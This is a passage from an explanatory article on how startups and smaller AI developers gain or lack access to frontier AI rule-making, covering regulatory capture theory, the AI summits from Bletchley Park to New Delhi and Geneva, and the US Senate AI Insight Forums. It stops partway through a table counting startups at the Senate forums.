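# Startups and smaller developers in AI policy forums and frontier AI rule-making

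## How firms get into AI rule-making, and why size matters

Since 2023, governments have drawn up rules for advanced AI through international summits, written consultations, expert drafting groups and private meetings with companies. Many of these rules concern frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, which laws usually identify by the computing power used to train them. A few large laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build most of these models and regularly take part in the talks. Smaller developers, which have far less money and staff, are less certain of a place in them. Some of these developers, and some of their investors, object that governments are writing the rules with the biggest companies and for those companies' benefit.

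### Access, cost and advantage

That objection usually combines three claims. The first is that no small firm took part when officials settled the text. The second is that complying takes a larger share of a small firm's money, because much of the work is the same regardless of a firm's size. The third is that a rule written without small firms ends up favouring their larger rivals.

A guest list is enough to settle the access claim, while the cost claim requires accounts or surveys. The advantage claim is much harder to establish because it requires evidence that the rule changed which firms win in the market. Accusing large firms of arranging that change also requires evidence that they tried to.

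Any one of the claims can be true while the others are false. A government could keep every startup out of a drafting group and then exempt them all from the resulting rules. It could also consult hundreds of startups and still adopt a reporting requirement that costs each of them as much as it costs Google. A costly rule may give no firm a competitive advantage, for instance if the firms paying for it do not compete with the large laboratories.

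### Small firms with opposed interests

"Smaller developer" covers at least three kinds of business. A rival model builder trains and sells its own general-purpose models, competing with the large laboratories on a smaller budget. An open-weight developer publishes its models' trained parameters so that anyone can download and run them. Many startups instead buy access to somebody else's model and build a product on it, such as a tool for searching contracts. The categories overlap. For example, the French company Mistral competes with the large laboratories and also releases open-weight models.

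Safety rules are especially hard for open-weight developers to follow. The policy analyst Dean Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that these developers often cannot monitor how people use a model after its release, and cannot guarantee its safeguards because users can remove them with little computing power. A company that runs its model on its own servers can manage a duty to monitor use, but for a company that gives the weights away, the same duty comes close to a ban on release.

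The negotiations over the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, show how a rule that helps one startup can hurt another. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed AI policy experts about industry influence. Two of the experts independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from requirements in the Act. Another interviewee described a broader aim within the industry of shifting duties from the companies that develop general-purpose models to the companies that deploy them. That shift would benefit Mistral as a model developer, but it would hurt a startup selling a product built on Mistral's model, because the startup would have to answer for a system whose training it never saw.

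A startup's supplier may also become its competitor. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) warned that makers of large general-purpose models could extend their market power into the products that other firms build on top. They also found lively competition among models behind the frontier, but strong pressure towards concentration at the frontier, where training is expensive and each extra use costs very little. Their analysis dates from 2023, but these costs still put a firm that wants to train the best model in a different position from one that wants to use it.

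### Four ways in

Invitation is the most selective route. The host of a summit or private briefing decides who matters, and good arguments won't get a firm in if nobody in government has heard of it. Hosts also tend to invite people they know. Wei and colleagues report that a former top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had become a policy executive at Microsoft, and that Microsoft was the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI forums. This does not prove that the aide's move got Microsoft the second seat. Much of the contact is less formal. The interviewees described salon dinners and private meetings, and one said that elected officials feel they more or less have to see lobbyists because refusing looks like a snub. Firms without lobbyists don't benefit from this.

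Open comment periods are at the other extreme, because anyone may respond. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, American federal agencies generally publish a proposed rule, invite comments and must consider them before issuing the final version. Submitting a comment costs almost nothing, but writing one that gets noticed takes expertise and staff time. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) gathered 13,698 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information. It set aside 10,452 as too short to hold much substance, most of them from individuals, and after further exclusions studied the remaining 2,664. The researchers, not the agencies, excluded these comments, but officials seem to have similar preferences. In a survey the paper cites, 115 former regulators at the Environmental Protection Agency valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

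Whether comments change rules is less clear. Early research found little sign that businesses had outsized influence through comments, but later work with more data found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, did. A separate analysis of 854 federal rules found that the binding text did not change in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment. Tran and colleagues found that business comments on AI contained less evidence than other comments of the same length, which counts against the idea that companies gain influence by overwhelming officials with research. Their categories do not separate startups from large companies such as Microsoft, so the finding does not show whether small firms do worse than large ones.

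A third route is to apply for membership of a drafting group or technical standards committee. The organiser announces places, firms apply, and the organiser checks that they qualify. Membership mostly takes expertise and time, because firms have to read successive drafts, attend meetings and propose wording for months. A large laboratory can assign a team, whereas in a ten-person startup the only person who understands the subject may be the one building the product. Delays widen this gap, because the smallest firms are the first to struggle to keep taking part. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues suspected some companies of deliberately slowing the work of AI standards bodies.

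Finally, a firm can sign a commitment, such as the voluntary promises on AI safety that the White House published in 2023. Signing is easy, but keeping the promise may require a testing team, security staff and money for outside evaluators. Signing is a way into rule-making because voluntary promises tend to become the basis for binding rules. Several interviewees told Wei and colleagues that companies' own safety policies and the White House commitments were setting the agenda for regulation. A firm that signs later, or not at all, faces rules shaped around what the early signers already do.

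### Why scattered firms organise badly

A small firm that cannot afford any of this alone might join with others. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why it often will not, even when every member of the group would gain.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a change to a draft law is worth $100 million to an industry and that a campaign for it costs $5 million. If the industry consists of two equal firms, each stands to gain $50 million, and either would pay for the whole campaign. If it consists of a thousand equal startups, each stands to gain $100,000, and none will spend $5 million for that. Each startup also has little reason to contribute its $5,000 share, because its contribution won't decide whether the law changes, and it will benefit from a change even if it pays nothing. So the startups don't fund the campaign, even though it would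 leave them $95 million better off as a group.

Olson thought a group could overcome this problem by being small or by offering its members something it withholds from everyone else, which he called a selective incentive. The American Medical Association attracted doctors with its journal and help in malpractice suits, and its lobbying power was a by-product. Olson's dictionary article *collective action* (2008) adds that people who would profit from entering a closed industry almost never have selective incentives to offer. This applies to AI, where a company that nobody has founded yet because of a rule has no lobbyist to oppose that rule.

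Olson's theory also gives small firms one advantage. A member with a very large stake will pay for lobbying whether or not others help, so small members can free-ride. Olson cites an estimate that in almost half of trade associations, a handful of members bore nearly half of the cost. But small members benefit only while their interests match those of the large ones. Two of the European experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that larger corporations may have more control over trade associations' decisions. On a question such as how to divide duties between model makers and deployers, that control could lead an association to take a position against its smaller members' interests.

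An investor can partly solve the problem for startups. A venture capital firm with stakes in many startups combines gains that are too small for each startup to pursue alone, so it resembles Olson's large member. Andreessen Horowitz announced in 2023 that it would fund political candidates who shared its views on technology policy. According to one interviewee, many elected officials took the announcement as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. Such an investor can make startups more prominent in policy debates, but it argues for its own views, which a startup that wants strict duties on its model supplier may not share.

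### Regulation as something an industry wants

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire the rules that govern them, and that those rules then work mainly for the industries' benefit. According to ProMarket (2021), an online publication on competition and regulation, Stigler drew on Olson's point that compact producer groups organise better than scattered consumers.

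Stigler's most useful point for AI is his explanation of why an industry would ask for rules when it could ask for cash. Cash would attract new entrants to share it, whereas control over entry keeps them out. His main example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

In the same article, Stigler also found that politics gives small firms more weight than the market does, though people who cite him in support of startups tend to leave this out. Under the American oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest received only 3.8 percent. Stigler thought this pattern was typical of industries with many firms. AI laws that exempt developers below a certain revenue or amount of training computation fit it fairly well.

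Few scholars now accept the thesis in full, and a retrospective in ProMarket says that Stigler "overclaims". But the thesis still has force in debates over AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) combines Stigler and Olson to argue that technology-specific rules entrench incumbents, and that companies such as Google and Facebook will probably shape the rules meant to restrain them. The argument rests on theory and on the history of earlier technologies since the printing press, so it is a reason to look for these effects in AI law but not yet evidence of them.

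The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a more exact mechanism in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), in which a firm gains from a measure that is expensive for everyone but more expensive for its competitors. This strategy is usually compared with predatory pricing, where a company sells at a loss now in the hope of recovering the money once its rivals have gone. A firm that raises its rivals' costs doesn't have to wait, because rivals with higher costs cut output or raise prices at once. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (1987) shows that the strategy can be profitable even if rivals stay in the market. The firm also does not necessarily need market power in the ordinary sense.

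Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that most of this theory concerned variable costs, which rise with every unit sold. Much of the work that AI rules require, such as writing a safety policy or hiring a compliance officer, is closer to a fixed cost. A fixed cost doesn't change the expense of serving one more customer, but it discourages founders from entering a market and investors from keeping a weak company alive.

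In this invented example, a rule costs every firm $2 million a year, and each firm's profit would otherwise be 10 percent of its revenue.

| Yearly revenue | Cost as share of revenue | Cost as share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% | 200% |
| $500 million | 0.4% | 4% |
| $10 billion | 0.02% | 0.2% |

The $2 million cost turns the smallest firm's $1 million profit into a $1 million loss. For the largest firm the cost is negligible, and it would be worth paying if the rule kept out even one serious competitor.

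The arithmetic is right but easy to misuse, because real compliance costs vary widely with the rule and the firm. An exemption for firms below a revenue threshold would reduce the cost in the first row of the table to zero. Revenue is also a poor measure of what a young, investor-funded AI company can afford. A laboratory with $10 million in sales and $1 billion in the bank can easily pay $2 million. One economist told Wei and colleagues that the argument about barriers to entry does not apply when a training run costs billions. That seems correct for firms that train frontier models, but not for a startup that trains no such model and still has to do the compliance paperwork.

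### What would prove capture

All of this adds to the charge of regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves the firms it governs at the expense of the public interest. The interviews by Wei and colleagues are the most direct evidence on how companies might achieve it in American AI policy. The researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 and approached nobody then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose models. Experts in 15 interviews mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and remedies officials consider. Advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence through academics in 10, withholding or selectively releasing information in 9, and status and the media in 7 each. Nearly all of these channels are easier to use with money, a famous name or exclusive knowledge of a leading model.

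Yet most of the interviewees did not think American AI policy was captured at the time. They mostly feared that capture would lead to rules that were too weak, or to no rules, the opposite of what startups describe. Only three mentioned the use of AI policy against competitors. One of them said companies were not yet seeking such protection because they had not managed to make money from AI, a reason that has since weakened considerably. Wei and colleagues add that some accusations of capture, including statements from Andreessen Horowitz, seem to serve the accuser's own interests.

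The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss set a demanding standard for proving regulatory capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), they call it "deeply insufficient" to show that a rule serves an industry well. An accuser should first state what the public interest requires, in terms that could turn out to be wrong, and then show that policy moved away from it towards the industry. The accuser should also show that the industry deliberately worked for that shift, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013), Carpenter and Moss list innocent explanations for a rule that matches a company's wishes, including ordinary representation and a real overlap between the company's interest and the public's.

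Two economists had found that American workplace-safety and environmental rules weighed more heavily on small firms, and called this predation by regulation. Carpenter and Moss also object to this claim about costs, because almost every rule leaves somebody better off and the pattern alone doesn't show what anyone intended.

The largest recent survey of the subject, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), found 249 instances of capture patterns in 100 articles about the AI Act negotiations and the summits in the UK, South Korea and France. The count shows how often reported events fit a pattern, but it doesn't show that the industry changed a rule. The most common pattern was the spread of narratives, chiefly that regulation stifles innovation, an argument small companies can use as readily as large ones.

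### The case for a short guest list

Leaving small firms out may sometimes be the right decision. Ball argues that new and dangerous capabilities are most likely to appear first at the frontier, where few companies work, and that a state with limited staff can govern those few. The leading companies' practices also tend to become the norm for everyone else. If officials need to know what an unreleased model can do in a cyberattack, they need to talk to the company that trained it, and startups that have never seen the model would add little.

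This is a strong argument for a narrow briefing about current dangers, but a weaker one for a drafting session, because rules outlast the facts behind them. Ball estimates that a capability becomes roughly ten times cheaper within about a year and so spreads to many more developers, and warns that a fixed threshold set at today's frontier will come to cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. Those firms would then be bound by rules they had not been consulted on. Ball proposes regulating frontier companies as a whole instead of every model above a threshold, which could keep both the number of firms consulted and the number covered small.

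## The AI summits, from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The British government kept the guest list short for the first summit, the AI Safety Summit held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. A month earlier, Matt Clifford, one of the organisers, had announced that around 100 people would attend, split roughly between ministers, heads of AI companies, academics and representatives of civil society. According to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023), he said the venue was small and the organisers wanted a focused meeting, and acknowledged that many startups and investors wanted to come. Companies would have to be "building the most powerful models" to attend.

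Later hosts let in far more people, and the Indian government recorded 600,000 participants in New Delhi in 2026. Small firms found it easier to attend as the summits grew, but there is little sign that they gained more say over what companies promised about safety.

### The Bletchley guest list

The day before the summit, the UK government published *AI Safety Summit: confirmed attendees* (2023), which has 120 entries: 27 governments, seven international bodies, 46 academic and civil society organisations, and 40 companies and related organisations.

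| Group | Number | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Large or long-established companies | 16 | Alibaba, Amazon Web Services, Arm, Darktrace, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Samsung, Sony, Tencent |
| Young companies training their own general-purpose models | 10 | Adept, Aleph Alpha, Anthropic, Cohere, Imbue, Inflection AI, Mistral, OpenAI, Stability AI, xAI |
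| Other younger technology companies | 8 | Conjecture, Databricks, Faculty AI, Graphcore, Helsing, Hugging Face, Scale AI, Trail of Bits |
| Non-profits, trade bodies and others | 6 | Apollo Research, EleutherAI, Frontier Model Forum, Omidyar Group, Rise Networks, techUK |

Some of these classifications are debatable. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) also found 34 technology companies among the 40 but counted 18 as established firms and 16 as startups or scaleups. The table gives the same split if OpenAI and Anthropic count as established firms.

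So the claim that startups were shut out is not literally true. Sixteen younger companies had places, not counting OpenAI and Anthropic, which were young but hardly small. Eight of the 16 were training models in competition with the leading laboratories. Open-weight developers with places included Mistral, Stability AI and the non-profit research group EleutherAI, which all released models for anyone to download. Hugging Face, which ran the main website for sharing such models, also had a place. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* described open source as left "out in the cold", which may be true of the agenda but is not true of the guest list.

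Startups that build products on other companies' models were almost completely absent from Bletchley. The closest to an exception was Faculty AI, a British company founded in 2014 that builds AI systems for clients. UKTN noted that the startups on the list tended to be older and larger. Most British AI companies are small: 88 percent had fewer than 50 employees, but these firms made only 28 percent of the sector's economic contribution, according to government figures quoted in *What do startups want from the AI Safety Summit?* (Alvarez Pineiro, 2023). For most of them, the closest thing to a representative at Bletchley was techUK, a trade association that also has very large members.

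### The complaint and Clifford's answer

Victor Botev, co-founder of the Oslo startup Iris.ai, told The Next Web (*Bedazzled by big tech, the UK’s AI summit is overlooking big issues*, 2023) that smaller firms and open-source developers pioneer new ideas but go unheard on regulation. He thought the 100 guests at the Bletchley summit were mainly world leaders and big technology companies. That is not quite right by number of organisations, since governments, international bodies and large companies made up 50 of the 120 entries on the guest list. Ekaterina Almasque, a partner at the venture capital firm OpenOcean, complained more carefully, and correctly, that the summit had shut out "many in the AI startup community". Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, which was on the list, praised the summit.

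Clifford had answered this complaint in advance. In posts on X quoted by Tech Monitor, he called himself a champion of startups, a plausible claim given that he ran the startup investor Entrepreneur First, and denied that the government was helping large companies to "pull up the drawbridge". He argued that companies building potentially dangerous systems should face more scrutiny, while those with a narrower focus should be free to innovate. On this view, an invitation to Bletchley was more a form of scrutiny than a privilege, and a startup selling contract software lost nothing by not attending.

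The guest list does not fit this defence very well. Sony, Salesforce, Darktrace and the German defence company Helsing were not building the most powerful models. There may have been good reasons to invite companies that weren't. Nvidia and Graphcore, for example, made the chips that AI runs on, and Trail of Bits knew about software security. But if the government invited some companies for other kinds of knowledge, model capability can't be the whole reason it left out firms that build on the most powerful models.

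The defence also assumes that frontier rules stay at the frontier, which is doubtful if capabilities get cheaper as fast as Ball estimates.

The uninvited founders' requests partly support Clifford, however. The chief operating officer of PolyAI, which makes voice assistants, asked for access to government data. The chief executive of Genie AI, a legal software company, wanted clearer copyright law. Others asked for easier access to research tax credits. These requests were reasonable, but a two-day meeting about catastrophic risks was a poor place to pursue them.

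James Clough, co-founder of Robin AI, another legal startup, wanted safety regulation to cover only serious risks, which is close to what the organisers intended. He said many people suspected that safety rules were a ploy by large companies to capture the sector, and that inviting early-stage firms would guard against both the capture and the suspicion. This argument is stronger than Botev's because startups would only need to be present as witnesses, without any special knowledge of frontier models.

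### The open letter

More than 100 civil society organisations made a wider complaint in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Connected by Data coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group, according to its *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023). The signatories called the summit a closed-door event and said it had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. The guest list supports their complaint about workers, because it contains no trade union. Civil society was better represented, with guests including the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Mozilla Foundation. Mozilla had signed the letter.

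Small firms appear in one sentence of the letter. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* quotes it as saying that small businesses and artists "are being squeezed out" while a few large companies gain more power. Despite this sympathy for small firms, the signatories and the startups wanted different things. The signatories' examples of harm included a worker being fired by an algorithm and someone being unfairly refused a loan because of a profile. Startups sell recruitment, workplace and lending software, so rules against these harms would fall partly on them. A summit run by the signatories might well have produced more duties for small firms than the Bletchley summit did.

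### Consultation outside the room

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: summary of pre-Summit engagement* (2023) describes 24 events held before the summit, most attended by ministers. Partners included techUK and the Founders Forum, a network for entrepreneurs, and officials held separate discussions with venture capital firms. Participants warned that complicated rules and compliance costs could favour technology giants over startups and lead to regulatory capture by companies often based abroad.

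The government had recorded the startups' main argument, but the argument's effect on the summit is much harder to establish. Officials said the views had helped shape the discussions at Bletchley, but they published the summary only a day before the summit, with a warning that it did not reflect government policy. They had also set the summit's five objectives before collecting the views, so the consultation could inform ministers but could no longer change what the summit was about.

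There was little binding text to influence. Only governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, 28 of them, according to a minister's statement to the UK Parliament. An analyst at the research firm Forrester told ITPro that the declaration would have no real impact on how countries regulated AI.

The smaller meeting on safety testing, held on the second day, mattered more to companies. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names ten industry participants: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. These companies, ten countries and the European Union backed testing new models before and after release, with governments taking a growing role. Three of the eight smaller model builders on the full guest list attended. Mistral was only about half a year old, so being young and small did not keep a company out if it trained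 models that governments cared about. No company that mainly built on other firms' models took part.

Even these participants did not always keep their commitments. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 on four major developers that had agreed to open their systems for testing before release. Three of them had not yet given the new British AI Safety Institute access.

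### The Seoul commitments

South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit, partly online, on 21 and 22 May 2024. A week earlier, Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, had met more than 50 senior business representatives at an event that techUK (2024) organised for its members. But only 16 organisations initially signed the summit's main result for companies, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024).

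Seven of the 16 signatories were large, established companies: Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and Samsung. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, as did two Abu Dhabi organisations, the technology group G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. The other five were smaller or newer rivals: Cohere of Canada, Inflection AI, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* described the companies that had made promises at Bletchley as a Western-centric group. Seoul corrected that to some extent but did less to bring in small firms. Adept, Aleph Alpha, Imbue and Stability AI had been at Bletchley but did not sign in Seoul. The announcement gives no criteria for choosing signatories, so they may have declined or not been invited.

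In the full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, due in France in early 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, give examples of such risks, and explain how the company would keep its models below the thresholds. Each company agreed not to develop or deploy any model it could not keep below them. The signatories also promised outside testing, protection against theft of unreleased models, and enough staff and money to meet these commitments.

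The text does not reduce the commitments for smaller companies. Mistral and Microsoft made the same ones, and much of the work is a fixed cost that weighs more heavily on Mistral. But the commitments cover only "frontier AI", which the text defines as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A company whose best model is a year behind the leaders could argue that it has to publish a framework and do little else. The text does not name anyone to decide whether a model qualifies, which gives flexibility to small developers and to any large company whose models have fallen behind.

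Open-weight developers also got wording they could accept. The security promises cover unreleased weights, so they don't stop a company from publishing a model. The head of the Technology Innovation Institute said in the same announcement that the institute would keep releasing its language models openly. These developers still face the harder problem of keeping a published model below a risk threshold, since safeguards that users can remove do little to help.

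This wording may owe more to Meta than to small signatories such as Mistral, since Meta also released open-weight models and had far more influence. The one visible difference of opinion also suggests that small signatories had limited influence. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, used his statement to praise the growing attention to disinformation, data security and bias, and asked for priority to go to the problems most likely to occur. The text he had agreed to calls for frameworks that focus on severe risks, and Cohere's own emphasis is hard to find in its core promises.

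The Seoul commitments probably matter most to firms that did not sign. Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, expected them to help lay the foundation for national regulation, and the Korean minister hoped they would become best practice across the industry. They have begun to spread. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists an article on how closely a set of commitments by Chinese companies mirrors the Seoul ones. On 7 February 2025 the British government added more signatories, which accepted a text that others had settled nine months earlier. MLex (2025) reported a significant increase in the number of Chinese companies.

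### Paris opens the doors

France held the third summit in February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit. The new name reflected a change of purpose, and the guest list also grew. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, Brookings Institution, 2026) puts attendance at over 1,000 and describes a meeting, held in the first weeks of Donald Trump's second presidency, that was dominated by enthusiasm for deregulation and hostility to talk of safety.

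A wider programme gave smaller organisations more to do. According to techUK's *AI Safety*, the organisers selected 50 projects from around the world to demonstrate uses of AI for sustainable development. WiredGov's *AI Safety Summit* describes a day in Paris that included a panel at Station F, the city's large startup campus, and evening receptions given by Anthropic, Mozilla and Amazon Web Services. A founder could meet officials and possible customers there. But teams selected for display are there to show what they have built, and a company that pays for a reception still has the advantage in choosing whom to talk to.

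British firms could also question officials in an online session for techUK members on 4 February, only days before the summit. Like the consultation before Bletchley, the session probably came too late for officials to rewrite anything in response to complaints.

### New Delhi

India's AI Impact Summit, held from 16 to 20 February 2026, was far larger than the earlier summits. Alanoca and Okolo put the recorded attendance at 600,000 and note that it was the first summit in the series without an invitation-only guest list. The attendance figure presumably includes visitors to the summit's AI Expo as well as delegates. NeGD's *‘Ask Our Experts’ Showcases Key Outcomes of India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), an Indian government press release, reports representatives from more than 100 countries.

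Business was a large part of the New Delhi summit. Nolan (2026) reports in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that the Indian government expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over two years. Most of the large sums came from conglomerates, including $110 billion over seven years from Reliance and its telecoms arm Jio. The investment firm Blackstone also led a $600 million investment in Neysa, an Indian startup that rents out computing for AI. Some policymakers told Nolan that the summit felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting, which may have made it more useful to startups looking for money.

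On 19 February, small model developers also joined larger companies in signing the summit's formal result, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Cohere and the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. Mistral is not on the list, although its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, gave a keynote speech about the danger of depending on foreign suppliers who could switch off access to AI.

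The commitments have little to do with dangerous capabilities. The signatories agreed to publish statistics on how people use their systems by the next summit, either directly or, in the wording reported by ThePrint, through "contributions to international efforts". The second option should help a startup that has no research team to analyse its own data. The signatories also agreed to improve the testing of models in languages and cultural settings that developers have neglected. Unlike at Seoul, they did not promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that delegates had discussed loss of control and national security urgently in the corridors, but none of it reached the official outcome.

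The promise on languages is the most likely example of small-firm influence in the summit series. Indian developers clearly care about how well models handle Indian languages. However, *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) credits years of research and advocacy by people working on natural language processing. It also isn't clear that the promise helps Indian companies. Better testing could encourage Google and OpenAI to improve their models in Hindi or Tamil, and a company like Sarvam would then face stronger competition in the market it knows best.

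### Attendance and influence

Between Bletchley and New Delhi, attendance rose from about 100 to 600,000, while the companies' promises moved from testing and risk thresholds to usage statistics and language tests. The larger crowds probably did not cause this change, and a summit with 100 guests in 2026 might have produced an equally mild text. The American government had turned against international oversight, and its representative in New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, rejected any centralised control of AI. France and India also wanted investment more than new safety duties.

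The series shows that a summit can admit startups to the event without admitting them to the negotiation. A founder at the New Delhi exhibition had about as little say in the wording of the frontier commitments as Botev had in Oslo in 2023. The companies that signed were selected separately, and coming from a host country seems to have helped. Naver and Samsung signed in Seoul, when South Korea was one of the hosts, and four Indian developers signed in New Delhi. At Bletchley, British guests such as Conjecture, Faculty AI and Graphcore had places that many foreign startups of similar standing did not. Host governments like to show off their own companies, so a small firm's chances may depend on where the next summit takes place.

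Signing a commitment also doesn't show that a company helped draft it. The governments' announcements contain no example of a small company getting a safety promise added, removed or reworded. This is weak evidence that small companies had no influence, because the talks are private and large companies' successes are mostly invisible too. Still, anyone who claims that wider participation gave startups influence over safety should be able to name a sentence that changed. So far, the clearest benefits are contacts, publicity and investment.

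Alanoca and Okolo found a similar gap for civil society. The New Delhi summit was open to the public, yet its organisers left civil society groups out of the main discussions on the fourth day, when the heads of the big technology companies were there. The summit's only all-women panel, where the former White House science adviser Alondra Nelson criticised this exclusion, was held in a distant room in the last session of the last day. The summit also overlapped with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. Alanoca and Okolo argue that as the official agenda narrowed, side events such as the Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium and AI Safety Connect became more formal meeting places for people working on AI ethics and safety.

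Alanoca and Okolo's criticism concerns researchers and campaigners, and they think companies already have too much control over the summits, so their argument needs adjusting before it is applied to startups. A small company can also get more out of a side event than a campaigner can, since it may find a customer there even if no minister is listening. But a side event gives neither of them a say in the declaration.

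### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the venue as the Palexpo exhibition centre and the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, will help shape the programme as the summit's delegate. The budget is modest, at about 6 million Swiss francs, and heads of state and government will not meet, to save money, according to Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027*. The government wants private money to cover part of the cost. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* reports that sponsors are to have no undue influence on the event. Small firms are unlikely to be among the sponsors.

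The Swiss have started consulting much earlier than the British did. The organisers held an invitation-only discussion on 1 April 2026, alongside an open call for written submissions, and sent the results to the government, according to Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available* (2026). The resulting report, ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026), recommends designing inclusion as a process instead of treating it as a feature of the event. AI adoption by small and medium-sized firms was a recurring theme. A series of preparatory meetings called Road to Geneva, also open to businesses, will run in the months before the summit, so startups can comment while the agenda may still change.

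In *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027* (2026), the business association digitalswitzerland invites companies to present their innovations at a large side event. The association is an official partner of the summit and expects to help shape it directly, so a Swiss startup may have more influence by joining the association than by exhibiting at the side event.

The responsible minister, Albert Rösti, wants the summit to end in a joint declaration, which the United Arab Emirates would develop further as host in 2028. He told a business audience in September that companies should largely set their own standards for trustworthy AI, according to Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026). If governments take that approach, small firms will need a place in the industry groups that write those standards at least as much as a place in Geneva. The Swiss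 have not yet said which companies they will invite to the main sessions or whether they will ask any for new safety commitments. The usage statistics promised in New Delhi are due by the summit, from Sarvam and Soket as well as Google.

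## Senate forums and public comment in the United States

In autumn 2023, Chuck Schumer hosted nine private, invitation-only AI Insight Forums in the Senate. Federal agencies have also repeatedly asked the public for written comments on AI, and one request in 2025 drew more than 10,000. Startups' share of the seats at the forums was larger than their share of those comments can have been, although far more startups were able to comment than to attend.

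### The AI Insight Forums

Schumer thought ordinary committee hearings were inadequate for a technology moving this fast. According to Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023), he chose three senators to lead the forums with him: Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The four called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group and later wrote that they had wanted each forum to include businesses "from startups to established companies", as well as academics, unions and civil rights groups. Their description did not include how a startup could get a seat.

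The first forum, on 13 September 2023, had 22 main guests, including Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) records that more than 65 senators attended but could not ask questions, and that the hosts kept the press out. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who attended, called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent". Young had defended the format in a statement to VentureBeat (*Senate meeting with top AI leaders will be closed door*), saying it would let senators explore the issues in depth while the committees kept control of legislation.

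The working group's list for that day has 31 names, because Schumer had asked the main guests to have a senior deputy there for the afternoon. Google, Meta and Palantir each have two people on this longer list. Wei and colleagues observe that only Microsoft had two representatives, but this is true at most of the main guests, and only if Bill Gates, whom the list describes as a former chief executive, counts as a Microsoft representative.

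### Counting the startups

The table counts privately owned companies founded since 2010 whose main business is AI or tools for checking AI systems. It leaves out investors, consultancies, non-profits and companies that were already publicly traded, such as the online lender Upstart. It also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which attended the first and eighth forums.

| Forum (2023) | Guests | Startups | Names |
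|---|---|---|---|
| Inaugural, 13 September | 22 | 1 | Hugging Face |
| Innovation, 24 October | 21 | 2 | Altana, Cohere |
| Workforce, 1 November | 15 | 0 | |
| High-impact uses, 1 November | 16 | 2 | Clearview AI, Hugging Face |
| Elections, 8 November | 18 | 0 | |
| Privacy and liability, 8 November | 16 | 1 | Abridge |
| Transparency and copyright, 29 November | 19 | 4 | Credo AI, Howso, Stability AI, Truepic |
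| Long-term risks, 6 December | 17 | 1 | Pindrop |
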